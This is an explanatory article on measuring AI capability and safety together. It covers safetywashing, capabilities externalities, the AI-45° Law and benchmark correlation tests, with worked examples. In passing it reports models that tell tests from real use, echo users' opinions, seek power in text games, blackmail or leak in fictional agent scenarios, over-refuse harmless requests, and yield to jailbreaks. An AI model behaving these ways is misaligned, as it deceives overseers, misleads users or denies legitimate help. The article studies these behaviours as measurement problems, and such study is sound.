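# Measuring AI capability and safety together: joint charts and balance metrics

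## Why capability and safety are measured together

Joint measurement of AI capability and safety means scoring a model on how well it performs tasks and how well it avoids causing harm, then looking at the two results together. The models are mostly large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and agents, which developers build by giving such a model tools and letting it act. Since 2022, several groups of researchers have proposed putting both results on one chart, and some of them want the two to rise together. The proposals differ considerably in what they measure and what they would require of developers. Researchers also use a few of the same terms across the proposals, but not always in the same sense.

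### From test items to scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare AI systems, and the raw result is usually a count. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, uses the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly. Readers take the 86% as evidence of a hidden property, such as reasoning ability or safety. That inference can be wrong even if the model gets the same score every time. The chapter describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose tasks came from a popular tutorial website. Models that memorised the site during training get the best scores, whether or not they can program.

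A capability score usually combines several benchmarks, most simply by averaging them. Instead of averaging, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then computed the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most, and used each model's value on it as its capability score. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models, so it makes some sense to treat capability as a single quantity. The score is relative, because zero is the average of the models in the study and a different set of models would shift every score.

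Testers produce a safety score by giving a model harmful requests, trying to trick it, or putting it in situations where misconduct would be rewarded, then counting how often it behaves well. If a measure counts failures, such as the share of attacks that succeed, they can invert it so that a higher score means a safer model. These scores are often cruder than they look. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, 11 of 22 models refused every request on one test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), so the test could not rank those 11. A perfect refusal rate also doesn't distinguish a careful model from one that refuses harmless requests too, a fault known as over-refusal.

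A safety score may also average results that do not rise and fall together. *DeepSight* (2026), a toolkit for safety evaluation, compares 14 models on tests of severe risks. The models' overall scores were within about 13 percentage points of one another, but eight different models came first on at least one test, and none came first on more than two. These results suggest that safety is harder to treat as a single quantity than capability is.

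In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evaluation gap" that affects both capability and safety scores: results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. They add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. This is a problem for safety scores, because good behaviour during tests is their only evidence.

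### General capability, dangerous capability and safeguards

Ordinary benchmarks are meant to measure general capability, which includes accurate answers, sound reasoning and competent action in typical situations. A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable severe harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping to make biological weapons. The two overlap. Bengio and colleagues point out that systems that write working code also help people create malware, so a developer cannot simply build the useful ability without the harmful one.

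A safeguard is a measure that keeps a capability from causing harm. Some safeguards, such as refusal training, change how the model responds. Others, such as limiting who may use the model and monitoring what they do with it, operate outside the model, so a safety score from tests of the model alone misses the protection they provide. Safeguards generally leave the capability in place. A model that declines to explain how to attack a power grid may still have the knowledge, which a successful jailbreak would bring out.

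### The case for measuring both

One argument for joint measurement is that an apparent gain in safety may really be a gain in capability. A larger model has learned more facts, so it repeats fewer falsehoods, and a developer can report the improvement as progress on honesty. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) covers 18 open models, from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, on the task of planning a robot's actions. Feasibility, the measure of planning ability, ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while safety awareness ranged only from 37.6% to 56.9%. The study treats the rate of safe plans as roughly the product of the two, so the rate can rise without any gain in safety awareness. If safety awareness stays at 50% while feasibility climbs from 20% to 90%, the safe-plan rate rises from 10% to 45%.

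More capable models do not always score higher on safety. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models turn to harmful actions, safety had a correlation of only about 0.10 with the models' ratings on LMArena, where users vote between rival answers. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which concerns human rights in everyday situations, found a similar result with newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on the harm score, on which higher is safer. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, the correlations between capability and safety within single developers' model families were positive in some families and negative in others, and averaged near zero.

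In *LPS-Bench* (2026), by contrast, which tests agents that operate a computer through long tasks, stronger agents were generally safer. However, the comparison excludes runs in which the agent failed to execute the task, and open models still acted on assumptions they had not checked. The relation between capability and safety therefore depends on the test, and measuring it requires both scores. The safety score adds little information if the two are highly correlated, but capability is a poor guide to safety if they are not.

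A different argument starts from risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, borrow a formula from the analysis of industrial accidents:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The formula is notional, and the multiplication sign means only that the terms interact. A chemical plant can reduce the risk of a leak by using milder chemicals, building far from towns, or giving its workers protective clothing. For AI, a dangerous capability increases the hazard, and safeguards can act on any of the terms. Neither a refusal rate nor a test of hacking skill is therefore enough to measure risk on its own. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) reports experiments with agents that are consistent with this. Capability had no simple relation to safety and instead magnified whatever safety profile a model already had, so the most dangerous agents were capable ones whose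 safeguards failed under pressure.

Capability and safety are also measured together because a level of safety adequate for a weak model may be inadequate for a strong one. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests answers ten out of every thousand. A weak model's ten answers may be no better than a web search, while each of a strong model's may save a competent attacker months of work, yet both models have a safety score of 99%. Hendrycks and Mazeika count reliability in "nines": a success rate *p* has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) of them, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. If each failure becomes ten times as harmful, the developer needs one more nine to keep the expected harm the same (one failure at ten units of harm instead of ten failures at one unit each). This calculation is simplified, because real harms do not come in units and a stronger model may also attract more attackers.

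Some developers already add safeguards as their models become more capable. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. *Towards AI-45° Law*, a 2024 position paper by Yang, Lu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes basic testing for models below an early-warning threshold and more rigorous assurance for models above it. The case for adding safeguards as capability grows is stronger for deliberate misuse than for accidents. Ren and colleagues observe that more capable systems are less likely to cause harm by mistake, so part of the extra safety needed against accidents may come with the capability itself.

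### One model on the plane

The capability-safety plane is a chart that plots each model as a point, with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical. Suppose a model called Heron scores 40 for capability and 60 for safety, both on a scale from 0 to 100. Its developer then trains a larger version, Heron 2, with some additional refusal training, and it scores 60 for capability and 70 for safety. On the chart, Heron 2 is 20 points to the right of Heron and 10 points higher.

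Whether this is a good result depends on what one wanted, and here people often run three claims together.

- **Both scores should be reported.** The developer of Heron has met this demand by publishing the two pairs of numbers. It would have met it equally well if safety had fallen.
- **Both scores should improve.** Heron 2 passes, with 20 points more capability and 10 more safety.
- **Both scores should improve at equal rates.** Heron 2 fails, because capability rose twice as far as safety.

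All the arguments above are reasons to report both scores. The argument about stronger models is also a reason to raise safety whenever capability rises. None of the arguments is a reason to raise capability. A developer could leave Heron's capability at 40 and raise its safety to 80 without contradicting any of them. People who want both scores to improve also need the premise that capability is worth having, which many of them would gladly accept.

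The claim that capability and safety should rise at equal rates is harder to defend. A stronger model may well need more safety, but this doesn't establish how much more. In the refusal example, when each failure became ten times as harmful, the refusal rate had to rise from 99% to 99.9%, or 0.9 percentage points. The claim also assumes that ten points of capability and ten points of safety are comparable amounts. Reporting both scores, or asking that both go up, doesn't require that assumption.

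### Two meanings of the capability axis

In the charts described so far, a move to the right is good, or at least not bad. Yang and colleagues treat capability as progress in their chart and see the problem as safety falling behind. Hendrycks and Mazeika decline to call capability good or bad in itself, since greater intelligence can help a system avoid failures but can equally help it do damage. Other charts put dangerous capability on the horizontal axis and safeguards on the vertical, so a move to the right means a growing hazard.

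The meaning of the chart's corners depends on which kind of capability the axis measures. If it measures general capability, the goal is the upper right, where models are both useful and safe. Models in the upper left are harmless but not much use. If the axis measures dangerous capability, the upper left is the safest corner. Models in the upper right could do great damage but have strong safeguards, so their safety depends on those safeguards holding.

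Dangerous capability can even appear on the vertical axis. Ren and colleagues include a test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons among their safety benchmarks, and they reverse its scoring, so a model that answers more questions correctly gets a lower safety score. Suppose Heron learns a good deal of virology and changes in no other way. It moves to the right on a chart of general capability, which pleases its developer. It also moves to the right on a chart of dangerous capability, which should worry the developer. If the tester counts dangerous knowledge as negative safety, Heron moves down.

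The right capability axis depends on the reason for measuring capability and safety together. Researchers need a general capability score to check whether a safety gain simply reflects a gain in capability. General capability is only a rough proxy for the abilities that could cause harm, which researchers need to know about to estimate risk.

### The proposals

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed that safety researchers report how their methods affect general capability as well as safety. Ren and colleagues' safetywashing test checks, across many models, whether scores on a safety benchmark simply follow general capability. Yang and colleagues proposed the AI-45° Law, under which capability and safety should ideally improve at the same rate, along a 45° line. Shanghai AI Laboratory trained its model SafeWork-R1 with the aim of improving both. Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance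 organisation, publishes a Risk Index that compares dangerous capability with safeguards. In their safety frameworks, developers specify which safeguards a model must have once it reaches a given level of dangerous capability.

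## The 2022 proposal to report safety gains alongside capability gains

Researchers normally show that a new safety method raises some safety score. Hendrycks and Mazeika think they should also show how it affects general capability. Most of their paper is a guide to existential risks from AI, meaning risks that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. In the fourth section, they argue that well-meant safety work can add to those risks, because a method that raises a safety score may also make the model more capable.

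### Models A, B and C

The argument uses a chart of three models, with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. Model A is the starting point. Improving only its safety score produces model B, which is directly above A. Improving both its safety score and its general capability produces model C, which is above A and to the right. In a hypothetical example, A scores 50 for capability and 40 for safety, B scores 50 and 60, and C scores 75 and 60. Anyone who reads only the safety scores will think B and C are equally good.

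Hendrycks and Mazeika regard B as the clearer improvement, though they don't claim that C is more dangerous than A. They consider C's effect on overall safety unclear because its extra intelligence could help it either avoid failures or do damage, and the safety metric captures only part of that. They compare this to the old distinction between intellectual and moral virtues, since someone can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind.

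Hendrycks and Mazeika call C's extra capability a capabilities externality, a rise in general capability that is a side effect of work on a safety metric. In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. A capabilities externality could also be harmful or beneficial, since they expect that humanity will eventually need more capable systems.

Truthfulness is their best example, because it sounds like a pure safety goal. They split it into accuracy, calibration and honesty. A model is accurate if it gets facts right, calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and honest if it doesn't assert things it believes are false. Progress on any of these can count as progress on truthfulness, but accuracy is a general capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty.

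Capability work can also improve safety unintentionally. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of general data, improves accuracy and several measures of robustness and monitoring. An agent that plans further ahead can accomplish harder tasks, and it may also be more careful about steps it cannot undo.

### A better ratio, or no capability gain at all

Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capability, which they loosely call the safety-capabilities ratio. They advise researchers who want to be more cautious to avoid capabilities externalities, leaving general capability roughly unchanged.

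With the invented numbers, A has a ratio of 40/50, or 0.8. B's is 1.2, and C's is still 0.8, which fits their comment that C does not improve the balance. A different C could improve it, though. Suppose a method raises safety from 40 to 60 and capability from 50 to 55. The ratio rises to about 1.09, so the method satisfies the weaker advice and fails the stricter. A more cautious method that lifts safety to 45 and leaves capability at 50 satisfies both, with a quarter of the safety gain. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't say how much safety a researcher should give up to avoid a small capability gain. (The ratio itself is a fragile quantity, because it depends on the units of both scores.)

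They give the stricter advice because they think safety research should improve safety by more than would have happened by default. If safety scores rise with capability anyway, and thousands of other people already work on capability, a safety researcher contributes most by finding the gains that those people won't produce.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) applied a similar test in *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a funding programme with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. According to *USD20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, an announcement that quotes the call for proposals, the programme excluded work that would "increase safety primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics". The word "primarily" makes this closer to the weaker advice, because a project with some effect on capability could still be funded if its safety gain came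 mostly from something else.

### Two measurements and a questionnaire

Under the proposal, researchers first measure how much their method improves the safety metric they care about, then measure its effect on metrics that correlate with general capability. The paper's examples of the latter are the reward a model earns in Atari games and its accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For a chatbot, the obvious equivalents would be tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding.

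Hendrycks and Mazeika also drew up an "x-risk sheet", a questionnaire for researchers to attach to their papers. In one question, researchers must describe a way their work could hasten general capabilities or the onset of existential risk. In another, they tick a box if their work helps with any of a long list of general goals, including reasoning, planning, efficiency, helpfulness and following clear instructions. By that list, much of the training that makes a chatbot usable is capabilities work. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that no single answer is decisive.

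The worked example is anomaly detection, the task of noticing when an input is unlike anything the model saw in training. A self-driving car, for example, should notice when it encounters something unfamiliar. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen anomaly as more unusual than a randomly chosen normal input. Guessing scores 50% and perfect detection scores 100%. Hendrycks and Mazeika plot this score against ImageNet accuracy for a range of image models. Ordinary models form a rising trend, so a developer can improve anomaly detection just by building a more accurate classifier. One method on the chart improves detection this way, and the resulting model is no safer than its accuracy would predict. The chart also shows that researchers can improve detection without substantially raising accuracy, which puts a model above the trend.

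This is good evidence that the stricter advice is feasible for anomaly detection in image classifiers, but showing that it is feasible for safety research in general would require the same comparison across many benchmarks. The second step also detects only changes in capabilities that researchers test. A method that improved an untested ability without changing ImageNet accuracy would appear to have no externality.

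Safety researchers still measure both safety and capability, though sometimes because they worry that a safety method will reduce capability rather than increase it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that improves a model's behavior by adding synthetic data to its training mix, and reports a marginal effect on general capabilities. The concern there is the "safety tax", the capability a developer loses by adopting a safety technique, because developers are more likely to use techniques with a low tax. Hendrycks and Mazeika share this concern, and their questionnaire includes a separate item on whether an approach trades off strongly against capability or economic value, since competitive pressure would then discourage its adoption. Under the stricter advice, the ideal method therefore neither raises nor lowers capability by more than a very small amount.

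### Differential technological development

The idea of favouring safety over capability comes from an older argument about technology in general. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argues that anything with large commercial potential is difficult to ban. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal if the technology is a self-replicating weapon. Governments and funders have some influence over how fast technologies arrive and in what order. Bostrom therefore recommends "differential technological development", or slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. In biology, this would mean developing vaccines, sensors and antiviral drugs before new biological weapons.

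Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned this into a proposal for research funders and regulators. Their model is climate policy, where low-emission technologies reduce a harm that other technologies cause. They suggest delaying or halting technologies that increase a risk, and advancing those that defend against the risk, make the risky technology safer or replace it. This requires foreseeing a technology's effects and changing its timing, and they find that both are sometimes possible. They presented the idea as a "responsible innovation principle" in an earlier version of the paper, but later offered it more modestly, as one perspective among others. The practice may date back to the Mohists of ancient China, who, according to Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development*, spread knowledge of defensive warfare in the hope of making aggression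 impractical.

Bostrom calls developments that help offence and defence equally "neutral" from a security perspective, which is roughly where Hendrycks and Mazeika put model C. The comparison is imperfect because a vaccine and a weapon are different products, so a government can fund one and forbid the other. A safety method goes into the same model whose capability is in question, which makes it much harder to advance safety while holding back capability. Bostrom also listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, arguing that its dangers were unavoidable at some point and that it could help with the other risks. Someone can therefore accept differential development and still reject the 2022 advice if they think that capable AI is itself protective.

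### Three objections and how well the replies hold up

Hendrycks and Mazeika answer three objections. One comes from researchers who say they must advance capabilities such as reasoning because some long-term safety problems can't be studied without them. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected, tractable safety problems can be studied now, that general capabilities are not neglected, and that safety researchers can let others build stronger models and then study those.

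This argument seems right for a researcher outside the leading companies, provided that the companies give outsiders access. It is less persuasive for safety teams inside a company that is building the strongest models, because the others who are supposed to build them are their colleagues. Safety researchers also need strong models. OpenAI reports in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a strategy statement published after ChatGPT's release, that its best safety work came from working with its most capable models. This is a reason for safety researchers to have access to such models, but a further argument is needed to show that they should speed up the models' development. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if capabilities advance twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use systems at any given level for safety work before the next level replaces them.

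The second objection is that a laboratory with the purest motives should race ahead and build powerful AI before anyone else does. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any laboratory could reliably keep a large lead over the whole field, and they think that even if one could, the same resources might reduce risk more if they went into safety research. *Against racing to AGI* adds that fierce competition pulls both human and AI labour away from the safety research that is supposed to make the race safe. This argument rests on plausible incentives rather than on measurement.

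Neither source refutes a more modest version of the objection, which is that a careful laboratory near the front, even without a large lead, may still influence how others behave and will have strong models to study. Bostrom allowed for something like this, since he counted neutral developments as an advantage when a responsible country makes them. But it is hard to decide who is responsible, because every laboratory can claim to be. Being near the front may also create a duty to stop. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist had called for a voluntary slowdown. In his own post, the chief scientist wrote that OpenAI would withhold further scaling "as needed".

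The last objection is that safety work makes people falsely confident, so companies release models sooner. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many companies clearly lack credible safety efforts, some having no safety research team, and that the community should guard against a false sense of security in the future. This is the weakest of the three replies because it concedes the objection and only treats it as a problem for later. Bengio and colleagues report that by 2025 several companies were adding safeguards to new models, so the objection now applies to at least those companies.

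Reporting both scores does not remove the problem either. A safety method might halve a model's vulnerability to misuse and leave its capability unchanged, which fits model B perfectly. Suppose the developer is reassured and triples the number of people with access, which triples exposure. Taken literally, the formula for risk (hazard times exposure times vulnerability) then gives 1.5 times the original risk. The method passed the strictest test in the paper, but risk rose because the developer widened access, which neither score records.

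### Human feedback and the later dispute

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika questioned the common view that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) teaches a model human values. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Hendrycks and Mazeika objected that the preferences usually concern tasks such as summarising text or writing code, and that users prefer smarter models. They preferred that researchers teach models about lasting human values, such as friendship or knowledge.

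The technique made models much more useful. OpenAI's InstructGPT was an early model trained this way, and its version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) performed as well as a model with 175 billion. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a researcher's blog post, recommends the technique even to people who care only about capabilities.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He doesn't think RLHF research is automatically good, and he objects to treating any progress in RLHF as progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A critic in the comments attributes most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. The critic guesses that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities, because it set off a race between Google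 and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. Christiano replies that RLHF made only a modest difference compared with simpler training, and that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good dialogues.

The disagreement depends on what would have happened without RLHF, which nobody can test, and the $10 billion figure is one person's guess. But the exchange shows that a safety method's largest externality may be outside the model. The two-step procedure compares test results with and without a method, so it can't detect investors changing their plans because a product is suddenly pleasant to use.

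Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, has a similar but milder problem. A researcher can study a model's internals without changing its scores, and the NSF programme explicitly welcomed this work. But a developer who learns why a model makes a mistake also has a better idea of how to correct it. A test at publication would show no capabilities externality, and any gain would appear later in somebody else's model.

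*From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes a more general version of this argument. Companies cannot make good use of unsafe or uncontrolled systems, whether for automated research or for products, so unsolved alignment problems may hold back capability. Even a method that produces a perfect model B could then speed up capability in the long run by helping to solve those problems. This is a serious difficulty for the stricter advice, because researchers can follow it on a benchmark and their work may still speed up capability later.

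The weaker advice is easier to defend, and OpenAI has endorsed something very close to it. *Planning for AGI and beyond* calls it a false dichotomy to discuss safety and capabilities separately, because they are correlated in many ways, but still says the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase. Hendrycks and Mazeika also warn against a "safety vs. capabilities" framing, but they tell researchers to measure each method's effect on both. OpenAI's statement gives no way to measure the ratio, and a company can easily believe a ratio is improving without ever having calculated it.

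*What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophy paper, defines safety research without any measurement. Under its definition, a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. The work on model C would qualify because its maker intended to reduce harm. This is a reasonable way to decide who belongs to a field, and it doesn't exclude people whose work has side effects, but it doesn't help a funder find out whether the work reduced risk.

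Other authors accept that side effects need reporting but are worried about a different one, misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) suggests that some alignment techniques could make catastrophic misuse more likely, since a system that reliably does what its operator wants will also do so for a malicious operator. It recommends that technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of this risk, much like an entry on the x-risk sheet. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) gives a similar warning about deliberate misuse of alignment methods. A method that makes misuse easier could still look ideal on the chart of A, B and C, with a higher safety score and no change in capability. Neither paper concludes that alignment research should stop. The 2026 paper explicitly opposes a halt, because criminals can more easily exploit models that lack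 safeguards and the harm from misaligned systems could grow as they act with less human oversight.

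## Do safety benchmarks measure something other than capability?

Hendrycks and Mazeika's procedure checks one safety method at a time. Ren and colleagues, in their NeurIPS 2024 paper on safetywashing, checked the benchmarks instead. If models rank in nearly the same order on a safety benchmark as on tests of mathematics and reading, a developer can raise its safety ranking just by training a larger model. On a capability-safety plane, every model would lie close to one rising line. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they cover are closely tied to general capability.

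### How the test works

The test starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark. Here is an invented example with four models. Maths and coding are the capability benchmarks, and the last two columns are safety tests.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 36 | 30 | −1.70 | 41 | 70 |
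| Q | 48 | 30 | −0.85 | 38 | 45 |
| R | 52 | 50 | 0.85 | 55 | 90 |
| S | 64 | 50 | 1.70 | 62 | 60 |

Benchmarks differ in their average scores and in how spread out those scores are, so the tester first puts them on a common scale by subtracting the benchmark's mean from each score and dividing by the benchmark's standard deviation (a measure of spread). The maths scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so P's 36 becomes −1.4. P's coding score of 30 becomes −1.

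The capability score is a weighted sum of these standardised results. Principal component analysis finds the weights that spread the models' scores out as far as possible, on the condition that the squares of the weights add up to 1. This weighted sum is called the first principal component. With two positively correlated benchmarks, both weights are about 0.71, so P's score is 0.71 × (−1.4) + 0.71 × (−1), or −1.70. The score captures 90% of the variation in the two capability columns because the maths and coding results mostly agree. If they were unrelated, it would capture only 50%.

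Ren and colleagues call the first principal component of their twelve benchmarks the capabilities component. It captured 71% of the variation among chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models, which developers have trained to predict text but not yet to hold a conversation or refuse requests. If the twelve benchmarks were unrelated, the first component would capture about 8% in a large sample. The chat models' scores on this component ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

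The last step is to compare the capability score with each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. This ignores the size of the scores and uses only their order:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's rank on one measure and its rank on the other. The correlation ρ is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In the example, the truthfulness ranking matches the capability ranking except that P and Q are swapped. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ is 0.8. For jailbreak resistance they add up to 10, so ρ is 0.

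There is no natural cut-off for a high correlation. Ren and colleagues note that the average correlation among their capability benchmarks was about 0.68, and that the correlation between the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, is about 0.82. They treat anything below 0.40 as low. They also repeated the comparison using the computing power used in training, which they could estimate for 21 of the chat models, and mostly got similar results.

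### Which benchmarks follow capability

These are some of the correlations for chat models. A higher safety score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

| What a model has to do | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about long passages | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Recognise ethical norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoid common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
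| Give answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Answer graduate-level science questions | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Treat groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resist jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −0.31 |
| Avoid seeking power in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.46 |
| Avoid echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lack knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

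QuALITY and GPQA are listed as safety benchmarks because researchers use them to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot easily check. A model raises its score on either one by getting more questions right, so it is not surprising that scores on both rise with capability.

In the ethics results, stronger models were better at recognising right and wrong in everyday situations but more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, so a model can apparently know more about ethics and still behave worse. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge tend to rise with capability, while scores on tests of behaviour tend not to. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring whether it holds.

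*Safetywashing* is generally sceptical of verbal arguments about which safety problems are separate from capability, and its best example is robustness to trickery. One could argue that a smarter model will be harder to fool, or that resistance to rare, hostile inputs has little to do with average skill. Each argument holds for some benchmarks. ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to defeat older models, had a correlation of about 0.82 with capability, while the correlations for three kinds of jailbreak were between −0.28 and −0.43.

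The choice of scoring rule can matter as much as the subject of the test. Researchers commonly score calibration, for example, in two ways. Root mean squared calibration error measures only the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Its correlation with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.20. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, had a correlation of about 0.96 with MMLU accuracy.

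The difference arises because the Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. A model that always gives 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, so its calibration term is zero, and its second term is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. For a model that always gives 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time, the calibration term is also zero, but the second term is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. Lower scores are better, so the second model seems much better calibrated when it is only more accurate. Ren and colleagues accept the Brier score for comparing calibration methods on a single model but consider it highly misleading for comparing different models.

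Developers don't always respect such distinctions. BBQ, a test of social bias, has two versions. In the first, the text doesn't contain enough information to answer the question, so a model that picks a member of some group may be relying on a stereotype. In the second, the text contains the answer, and a model mainly has to read it. Scores on the first version had a correlation of −0.37 with capability, and scores on the second had a correlation of 0.77. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting the second version, which exists as a comparison for the first, as a safety metric.

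They recommend that creators of safety benchmarks report how the benchmarks correlate with capability, and that researchers look for safety properties that don't already improve with capability. They think developers should claim better safety only when it has improved disproportionately more than the model's other properties. They don't think it is enough to ask people to hold the model constant when comparing safety methods. Image recognition researchers once used metrics that controlled for capability, but later work moved away from them.

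Ren and colleagues correctly say that the weapons-knowledge benchmarks at the bottom of the table are not prone to safetywashing, because a developer can't improve its WMDP score by making a model more capable. But WMDP's correlation with capability is still very strong, at −0.88. Reversing the models' capability ranking predicts their order on WMDP about as well as the original ranking predicts their order on QuALITY, so WMDP is largely a capability benchmark with the sign reversed. Correlations near zero are better evidence that safety benchmarks measure something other than capability, and fewer than half of the rows above are close to zero.

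### What a high correlation leaves open

Scores on a safety benchmark can correlate with capability even when the benchmark measures a real hazard. Suppose a chatbot that answers medical questions makes a false statement in 10% of its answers, and a larger version does so in 4%. Patients are better off with the larger version, even if it improved only because it is more capable.

Ren and colleagues don't deny this. Like Hendrycks and Mazeika, they want safety researchers to leave such gains to others and work on problems that larger models will still have. They even count it as a success when a widely adopted safety technique makes a property improve with capability, because later models then get better on it without further research. By that standard, a high correlation may result from good past safety work.

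This makes "safetywashing" a harsh word for some of the cases it covers. A developer that reports that its model repeats fewer falsehoods may be telling the truth, but it misleads people if it implies that its safety work caused the improvement or that the model is now safer overall. The WMDP results are a good reason to doubt that the model is safer overall, since the models that repeated fewer misconceptions also tended to know more about weapons. Safetywashing also doesn't require deliberate deceit. Ren and colleagues mention corporate public relations, researchers who describe capability work as safety work to attract grants, and readers who assume that anything from a well-known safety team is safety research.

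A correlation across models also doesn't show what causes a score. Large models often come from rich companies, which can also afford more safety training. Capability and safety would then rise together even if neither affected the other. The comparison with computing power doesn't rule this out, because rich companies can buy more computing power too.

The paper's appendix contains good evidence that training affects the correlations. The correlation between capability and resistance to human-written jailbreaks was −0.79 among base models and −0.31 among chat models. A likely explanation is that a weak base model can't write anything very harmful, so attacks on it fail and it looks safe. Developers then train chat models to refuse, so capability predicts their resistance less well. The correlation therefore depends partly on how developers trained the particular models in the set. Finding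 out whether a safety method works still requires comparing results with and without it, as Hendrycks and Mazeika described.

The sample of 26 models is also small. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.81 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.62 to 0.91, so TruthfulQA's link with capability is fairly secure. A correlation of 0.40, the upper limit for a "low" correlation, has an interval from almost 0 to 0.68. These intervals are probably too narrow, because eight of the 26 models are Qwen-1.5 models that differ mainly in size. Benchmarks in the middle of the range could easily be classified differently with another set of models.

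### Evidence from newer models

The 26 chat models all date from 2024 or earlier. Ren and colleagues mostly left out closed models, which developers don't release for others to run, because some scores were difficult to compute for them. When they added GPT-4o to a modified version of the scale, it scored clearly higher than every open model.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* examines this question for AI agents. It covers different safety benchmarks and measures capability by only two tests, MMLU and GPQA, so it isn't a replication. Among about 20 models from 2024 and 2025, capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success on retail customer-service tasks. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44, and with resisting jailbreaks it was 0.08. When the audit expanded to about 40 models, the two safety correlations moved to −0.16 and 0.34, but neither change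 was statistically clear. Capability predicted task completion fairly well but did not reliably predict safe behavior.

The scoring rule also affected the correlation with capability in R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, rewards a model for catching unsafe records, and it correlated at 0.76 with MMLU. Specificity, the share of safe records that a model labels safe, correlated at only 0.16. A program that labelled every record unsafe would get an F1 of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models scored.

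The audit also shows that correlations from small samples can mislead. The correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85 for the first nine models but fell to 0.16 with 20. Two safety scores seemed to trade off against each other among seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 among 18.

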